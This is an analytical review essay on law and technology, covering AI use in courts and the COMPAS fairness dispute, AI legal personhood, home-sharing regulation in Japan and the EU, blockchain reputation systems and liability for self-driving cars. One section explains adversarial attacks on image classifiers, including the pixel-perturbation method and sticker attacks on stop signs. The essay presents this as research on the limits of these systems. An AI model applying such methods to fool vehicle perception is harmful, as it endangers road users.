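Large language models do produce reasons for their decisions. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic, while sympathy had swayed the judges. Someone who values following precedent will prefer GPT-4o's approach. But the judges may have been responding to something that mattered, and the experiment can't settle whether they or GPT-4o decided correctly.

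The most relevant 2026 evidence on routine cases is the default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues, in which the AI assistant helped students by pointing them to passages in the case file. A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has the evidence and time to disagree. Estonia's payment orders have no such case file, so having AI assist and humans decide would add little protection there.

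### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Kerikmäe warned mainly about COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2023 he said it rested on biased data and led to worse treatment of Black and Latino people. At a later seminar, according to TalTech, he said that COMPAS "was found to be racially biased". That finding is disputed in published work.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged again within two years. Among those not charged again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures supported this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59%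 of the white defendants with such scores were charged again. The main comparison did not include Latinos, and ProPublica could not inspect the data behind the formula.

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Two groups have 100 people each, and a score identifies 80% of the reoffenders in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
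| Others flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Warnings that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

People who get a warning are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, which was Northpointe's point. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a warning as those in the other group, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica criticized.

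The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *v* the share of warnings that are right. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the score makes no false warnings or catches no reoffenders. If the designers raised group B's rate of wrongful flags to 20% to match group A's, they would flag 16 innocent people along with the 16 reoffenders, and only half of group B's warnings would be right. Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general point in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result.

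The arithmetic doesn't rule out bias in COMPAS. New charges are an imperfect measure of reoffending, and if police watch one group more closely, its reoffending rate, *p*, will look higher than it is. Kerikmäe's complaint about biased data may be correct in this sense, but neither side's figures prove it. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most, which is a question of legitimacy rather than accuracy. That decision is harder to debate when the formula is secret. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because he couldn't examine the COMPAS formula. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider the scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits, but could not let the scores determine a sentence.

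### Rules for courts

Kerikmäe said that French law firms adopted software to predict judges' behaviour and that France then banned it. The French law of March 2019 is narrower than that. It forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Companies may still predict a case's outcome from its facts. The law protects judges from pressure, but it also makes it risky to investigate whether a particular judge treats some groups more harshly, the kind of question ProPublica asked about COMPAS.

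According to Terekhov, AI in China's "smart courts" checks each draft judgment against a central database and alerts the judge if the reasoning departs from the usual pattern. Kerikmäe had dismissed a similar proposal as impossible in practice, because only a higher court may review an independent judge. The Chinese system shows that such checks are possible, so his objection works better as an argument that courts shouldn't use them.

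Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The resulting duties include assessing risks, using good training data, ensuring human oversight and telling people that AI played a part in their case. Tools for purely administrative tasks are exempt. The Act also bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. A tool like COMPAS, which also uses criminal history, would more likely count as high-risk than be banned.

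The ban has applied since February 2025. Under the Act as passed, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

These duties may not apply to Estonia's payment order software. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and software that fills in a form and counts 15 days does not do this. A chatbot that summarises case law for a judge could therefore face stricter rules than a program that generates enforceable orders. The Act applies to a particular kind of technology, but the payday loan cases show that simpler technology can also cause harm.

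According to the University of Oxford's summary of Estonia's court plan for 2024–2030, AI will first take on translation, transcription and document handling and help with drafting. In a second phase it will manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and prepare draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges will keep final responsibility. In 2020, Kõve had described a larger role for AI, saying it might one day resolve some standard matters "from beginning to end", with people involved only in disputes and appeals.

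The courts have started on this plan. Margit Lauri, an adviser on courts at the justice ministry, lists translation, transcription, the removal of personal data and an AI assistant among current uses. Lauri's *Towards fully digital courts with AI* describes the next step as using AI to prepare first drafts of judgments. Lauri also proposes that AI check lenders' claims for responsible lending before they reach a judge. If lenders had to submit the evidence, these checks would address the gap that stopped the payday loan cases. They would also bring AI much closer to applying the law to the facts, and so probably into the high-risk category.

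### The digital person

Kurki explains in *Legal Personhood* that most lawyers understand a legal person as a being that holds, or at least can hold, rights or duties. It need not be human. Lehrberg notes that Swedish law counts companies, foundations, public authorities and even the estates of the dead as legal persons. Magnusson Sjöberg tentatively proposes adding algorithms to the list "under certain circumstances".

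She begins with transactions between software agents. If one company's agent orders steel from another's at a price no employee has seen, a court might hold that nobody made the contract, because the software is neither a human nor a legal person. She warns that people and organisations could suffer losses if the law fails to recognise such deals. She sees similar gaps in the law on pricing algorithms, consumer profiling and liability for self-driving cars.

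The usual reply, which seems sufficient for ordinary contracts, is that the two companies made the contract and the software was their tool. A 2005 UN convention on electronic contracts takes this approach, providing that a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. *Kan Artificiell Intelligens ingå avtal?* (Haraldsson, 2022), a Swedish student thesis, likewise concludes that AI has no legal personhood but may sometimes act as an agent for an existing person.

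Assigning responsibility for harm is harder. Teubner (2018), in *The Status of Autonomous Software Agents in Private Law*, identifies three risks: software may act on its own, people and software may act so closely together that their contributions are hard to separate, and many systems may interact. When many systems interact, it may be impossible to tell whose program caused a loss. Teubner favours a new legal status for software agents, but not full personhood.

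Making a program a legal person doesn't provide money for its victims. Someone would have to fund or insure it, and the law could require the operator to buy the same insurance without creating a new person. A digital person with few assets might even help a company avoid paying compensation. Magnusson Sjöberg's idea is stronger in the modest form she gave it in 2019, as a conceptual model for discussing accountability when algorithms change through machine learning. Lawyers can use such a model to find gaps in responsibility without giving software rights.

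Novelli, Floridi and Sartor argue that the debate on AI personhood widens or narrows depending on whether people are optimistic or sceptical about technology. Legislators have not become more open to AI personhood as AI has progressed recently. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also deny AI personhood and make owners and users responsible for the harm it causes.

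## Platforms, self-driving cars and the rules proposed for them

The Ohio bill would hold owners and users responsible, which is harder to do on a sharing platform. Owners and users there are often strangers, and the company that connects them may not own the room or car. Several chapters of the book discuss what the law should require of each party.

### From matching to rating

A stay booked on Airbnb shows how a sharing platform usually works. A host lists a room and sets a price, and Airbnb shows the room to people searching for dates when it is available. When a guest books, Airbnb takes the payment, keeps a fee and normally holds the rest until about a day after check-in, which gives the guest time to complain. Host and guest then have 14 days to review each other. Neither can read the other's review until both have written one or the 14 days are over, which makes it hard to retaliate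 for a bad review.

Uber follows the same sequence but generally sets the fare and chooses which driver to offer the trip to, so its drivers have less independence than Airbnb's hosts. On both services, people start out untrusted and earn a reputation by behaving well, as Dell'Amico describes in *Webs of Trust*. He objects that the platforms don't share these records, so a driver with five years of excellent ratings has to start again on a rival platform.

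The editors class Uber and Airbnb as sharing between individuals, unlike Zipcar, which owns its cars. Driverless taxis make ride-hailing more like Zipcar's business, because a company supplies the car and there is no driver.

### The $335 billion forecast

PricewaterhouseCoopers' forecast of $335 billion in potential global revenue by 2025 is the total for five sectors: accommodation, car sharing, finance, staffing, and music and video streaming. Streaming is a strange inclusion because a subscriber who watches a film isn't using anyone's spare asset.

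Nobody publishes a total for the same five sectors, but the largest companies publish accounts. In 2025 Uber had revenue of about $52 billion and Airbnb about $12 billion, together less than a fifth of the $335 billion forecast. But a platform's revenue is mostly the share it keeps of what customers pay. Customers spent about $193 billion through Uber and $91 billion through Airbnb, together about 85% of the forecast. Uber's figures also include food delivery and freight, which were not among the five sectors. The sharing economy clearly grew a great deal, but whether it reached the forecast depends on whether one counts revenue or customer spending, and on which services one includes.

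### Home-sharing in Japan

Japan legalised home-sharing nationwide with an Act passed in 2017 that took effect in June 2018. Yuichiro Watanabe's chapter covers the three years of negotiation behind the Act and the older rules, which had hardly changed since 1948. Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues call the Act the world's first national law to legitimise home-sharing, though Portugal arguably did so earlier with a 2014 decree that let people rent homes to tourists after a simple registration.

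The *Private Lodging Business Act* (2017), in Japanese Law Translation's official translation, lets a host in Japan take guests for up to 180 days a year by notifying the local authority instead of applying for a hotel licence. The host must keep a register of guests, explain to them how to avoid disturbing the neighbours, answer complaints promptly and report the number of days let. A host who is away during a stay must usually hire a registered manager. Anyone who finds guests through an intermediary must use a registered one or a travel agent.

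Watanabe raises three problems: the Act's reach outside Japan, its inconsistency with other Japanese laws on digital platforms, and local ordinances that he considers illegal because they add restrictions beyond the Act. He suggests the Act might not be the best model for other countries.

Whether the rules cover foreign companies matters because those companies run some of the largest platforms. If only companies based in Japan had to register, a foreign platform could advertise homes that its Japanese rivals had to refuse. A duty on every platform is fairer, but it is harder to enforce against a company with no office in Japan. The Act itself may be inconsistent, since a travel agent and a home-sharing platform can arrange the same stay under separate statutes.

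The dispute over local ordinances is about Article 18, which allows local authorities to limit the period of rentals in particular areas, as far as necessary to stop noise and similar problems from spoiling the neighbourhood. A ban on weekday guests does limit the period, since a host who can take guests only two nights a week has 104 nights a year, well short of 180. A year-round ban is harder to fit within the wording because it leaves no period at all, so Watanabe's claim that the ordinances are illegal is stronger against year-round bans than against weekday bans.

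In The Jakarta Post's *In Japan, new rules may leave home-sharing industry out in the cold* (2018), national officials also warned that excessive local limits could defeat the law's objectives, but said they couldn't force local governments to relent. Most hosts still had no registration number in June 2018, when the tourism authorities told them to cancel bookings, and Airbnb removed four-fifths of its roughly 60,000 Japanese listings, according to The Economist's *Why Japan’s sharing economy is tiny*.

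Conflict over short-term rentals returned as the market recovered. All 23 of Tokyo's central wards now have their own extra rules for these rentals (Baseel, 2026, *Tokyo cracks down on Airbnb-style rentals*). Shinjuku has more than 3,900 rentals, the most of any municipality in Japan. It received 1,334 complaints and inquiries about them in fiscal 2025, over 500 more than the year before (News On Japan, *Shinjuku to Ban Short-Term Rentals in Residential and School Areas*). The ward plans to prohibit rentals in residential areas and near schools, with exceptions such as for owners who live on the premises and manage them properly. It estimates that about 2,000 existing rentals could have to close (Semans, 2026, *Shinjuku Moves to Ban Airbnb-Style Rentals Where People Actually Live*).

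Shinjuku can at least cite complaints. In neighbouring Bunkyo, the assembly voted in October 2026 to extend a weekday ban to the whole ward from January 2027, including the commercial streets around the Tokyo Dome stadium. According to News On Japan's *Tokyo Ward Expands Short-Term Rental Restrictions*, one member said that waiting for local problems to get worse would be too late. Article 18 refers to preventing harm, but a ward-wide ban on weekday guests, adopted before the trouble has arrived, is difficult to defend as no more than necessary.

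Watanabe identified the right conflict, but his fear that local rules would prevent the sharing economy has not come true so far. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Zahl der Minpaku wächst trotz strengerer Regeln* that the number of rentals keeps growing. The ordinances also complicate the editors' call for flexible regulation, because cities have used the flexibility of local rules to make them stricter.

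The EU divides responsibilities in a similar way. Its short-term rental law, Regulation 2024/1028, has applied since 20 May 2026. Where a country or city requires hosts to register, platforms must display each host's registration number, make random checks and regularly send the authorities data on nights and guests. The regulation leaves any limit on the number of nights to cities, whose restrictions must be justified and proportionate under EU law. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice accepted that a shortage of long-term housing can justify a permit system like the one in Paris.

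The EU went against two of Watanabe's three points. Its regulation covers any platform that serves hosts in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and allows local limits. The regulation does address his complaint about consistency, since its drafters wrote it to fit with the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms.

### A reputation that people can take with them

Craig Calcaterra and Wulf Kaal wanted to end the platforms' control over ratings. Their chapter describes Semada, a network in which users would hold their own reputations on a blockchain and use them elsewhere. Semada's *Definitions and Naming Convention* lists three parts: a public forum for evidence of work, a "bench" of anonymous experts, and a "validation pool" in which the experts bet on whether a piece of work is good. *DAO spec*, a later specification based on a 2018 paper by Calcaterra, sets out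 the steps in more detail:

1. A customer pays a fee and a worker does the job. The worker then posts evidence of it in the forum.
2. The fee creates new reputation tokens. The software bets half of them that the work is good and half that it isn't.
3. Experts bet their own tokens on either side until the time runs out.
4. If enough of the tokens are on the side of approval, the worker receives the new tokens that were bet in favour. Experts who bet against the work can lose their tokens to those who backed it.
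5. The network shares the customer's money among all members according to how many tokens they hold. The worker gets no direct payment for the job, only a larger share of future fees.

Suppose a fee creates 100 tokens, and experts bet 300 in favour of the work and 50 against. Half of the new tokens go to each side, bringing the totals to 350 and 100. If the rules require two-thirds approval and losers forfeit everything, the work passes with 78% and the worker gets 50 tokens. The approving experts divide the 100 forfeited tokens in proportion to their bets, so one who bet 30 gains 10.

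The design deals well with fake accounts. Power depends on tokens, so a thousand accounts with one token each have no more of it than one account with a thousand. Buying control is also expensive. If *T* tokens exist and an attacker pays fees that create *M* more, the attacker's own half is a share of

(*M*/2)/(*T* + *M*),

which stays below one half however large *M* becomes. An attacker who also bets in the pools can win some of the other half, so a takeover remains possible. Semada's *Attack Resistance* puts its price at about six times the value of all the existing tokens. The attacker could also buy tokens from other members, which may be why the later specification makes them non-transferable.

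Judging the quality of work is harder. An expert gains by predicting what most other experts will approve, which isn't always the same as being right. Semada's *Hard and Soft Protocols* treats the loss of tokens after every vote against the majority as a useful incentive. Semada delays the announcement of results so that experts can't copy each other, but an expert who spots what the others have missed still loses tokens. An anonymous expert also can't tell whether a rented flat was clean, as an Airbnb guest can. In the later specification, the customer also approves or rejects the work, which brings back something close to an ordinary review.

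No marketplace appears to have adopted the system. Developers built a prototype, and DAO Governance Wiki's *DAO Governance Framework project* lists a demo of its successor and includes "gig jobs" among the planned uses. Similar projects have struggled. *The rise and fall of DAOstack*, a study of another platform for blockchain organisations, found mostly small, short-lived groups and economic incentives that didn't work. According to Coinlive, the company behind OpenRank, a decentralised reputation system, is closing because it found no workable business model, despite producing scores for more than 10 million users. OpenRank's failure is more telling because people used its scores. Workers and hosts benefit from a reputation they can take to other platforms, but a successful platform has little reason to help them leave.

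The law can supply that reason. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, people who work through a labour platform can take their personal data, including ratings and reviews, to another service. This provides part of what Calcaterra and Kaal wanted, without needing a blockchain. But the directive doesn't require rival services to accept the ratings, and it covers drivers and couriers, not people who rent out rooms.

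The directive otherwise differs from their approach by keeping the central platform and giving it duties. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the law presumes an employment relationship when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. No chapter of the book is mainly about whether such workers are employees, although courts in several countries were already hearing cases on this question by 2020.

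### A stop sign that a computer misreads

Van Uytsel and Vargas begin their chapter, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), with an experiment in which a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images, mistook an altered stop sign for a speed sign. They conclude that the technology can't yet overcome such tricks and that the question of who pays for the resulting accidents could delay self-driving cars.

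The trick works because many tiny changes add up. A classifier turns an image into numbers for the brightness of its pixels and calculates a score for each label. In the simplest case, the score for "speed limit" is a weighted sum,

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is a pixel and each *w* is the weight that the classifier gives it. An attacker who can change each pixel by a small amount *ε* brightens those with positive weights and darkens the rest. The score then rises by *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a change of 1% of the brightness range, each pixel adds only 0.0005, but the score rises by 5. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed in 2014 that they behave enough like one for the method to work.

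Because a vandal can't adjust each pixel in a car's camera image, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in 2018. Their classifier identified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see, though a passer-by might have taken them for graffiti. The researchers knew exactly how the classifier worked, and they tested it alone rather than in a complete self-driving car. A car that has the stop sign on its map, or recognises the junction in other ways, doesn't depend on a single reading of the sign.

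Commercial robotaxis now provide better evidence on safety than was available when the chapter was written. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where misread stop signs should do the most harm. The researchers work for Waymo, and matching human and robot driving is difficult, but the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The mileage is too small to compare deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million.

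Two of the best-known robotaxi failures happened in San Francisco, and neither involved doctored signs. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but so many sent remote staff requests to confirm this that replies were delayed, and stopped cars blocked the streets.

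### Who should pay after a crash

Van Uytsel and Vargas prefer no-fault liability for manufacturers, who would have to compensate victims without proof that anyone was careless. They think this would keep manufacturers careful and make the cost more predictable. They reject liability for the car's operator as unfair. They also consider building roads that communicate with cars, but warn that victims could then spend years in court against a "complex web" of companies.

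The weak point of no-fault liability is that its cost to manufacturers is hard to predict. It removes the dispute over whether the manufacturer was careless, but the amount owed can still be disputed. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, argue that American manufacturers are right to worry about the extent of their liability. Insurance or a limit on damages would make the cost more predictable, though a limit would leave some victims without full compensation.

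The objection that it is unfair to hold an operator liable for a software error it couldn't have prevented is also weaker now. Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the service, so the operator is the company best placed to fix the error. In Austin and Atlanta, however, several companies are involved, since customers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also handles charging and cleaning with a partner.

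Teramoto wants lawyers to ask first who can prevent accidents. He sees safe driving as the product of a network and calls lawyers careless if they discuss its costs without considering telecom companies. San Francisco's power cut partly supports him. Cars with working sensors still caused trouble because they depended on traffic lights and remote staff. The Cruise case supports him less, since nothing suggests that a better network would have helped the car detect the person underneath it. His approach is useful for planning roads and technical standards, but an injured pedestrian can't be expected to work out which part of the network failed.

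The two views are compatible if somebody pays the victim first and the companies divide the cost later. Under a law Britain passed in 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to van Uytsel and Vargas's proposal. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer is liable without fault, but only if the product is defective, so a crash alone isn't enough. EU manufacturers have been liable on this basis since the 1980s, but the directive gives claimants new help with proof. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) list unpredictability and opacity among the features that set AI apart from older vehicle technology, and both make a defect hard to prove. Under the directive, courts can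 order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Under the directive, if a defect helped to cause the crash, the manufacturer owes just as much even if a vandal's stickers also contributed. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them.

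The EU accepted only part of Teramoto's argument about telecoms. A live traffic-data service can count as part of the car if the manufacturer controls it, but internet access doesn't. But a car that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective, so the manufacturer has to plan for network failures.

A claim against the telecom company itself would normally depend on national law, which often requires proof of carelessness. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove where AI was involved. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a careless act had led to the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to show fault, contrary to van Uytsel and Vargas's preference. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because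 it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.
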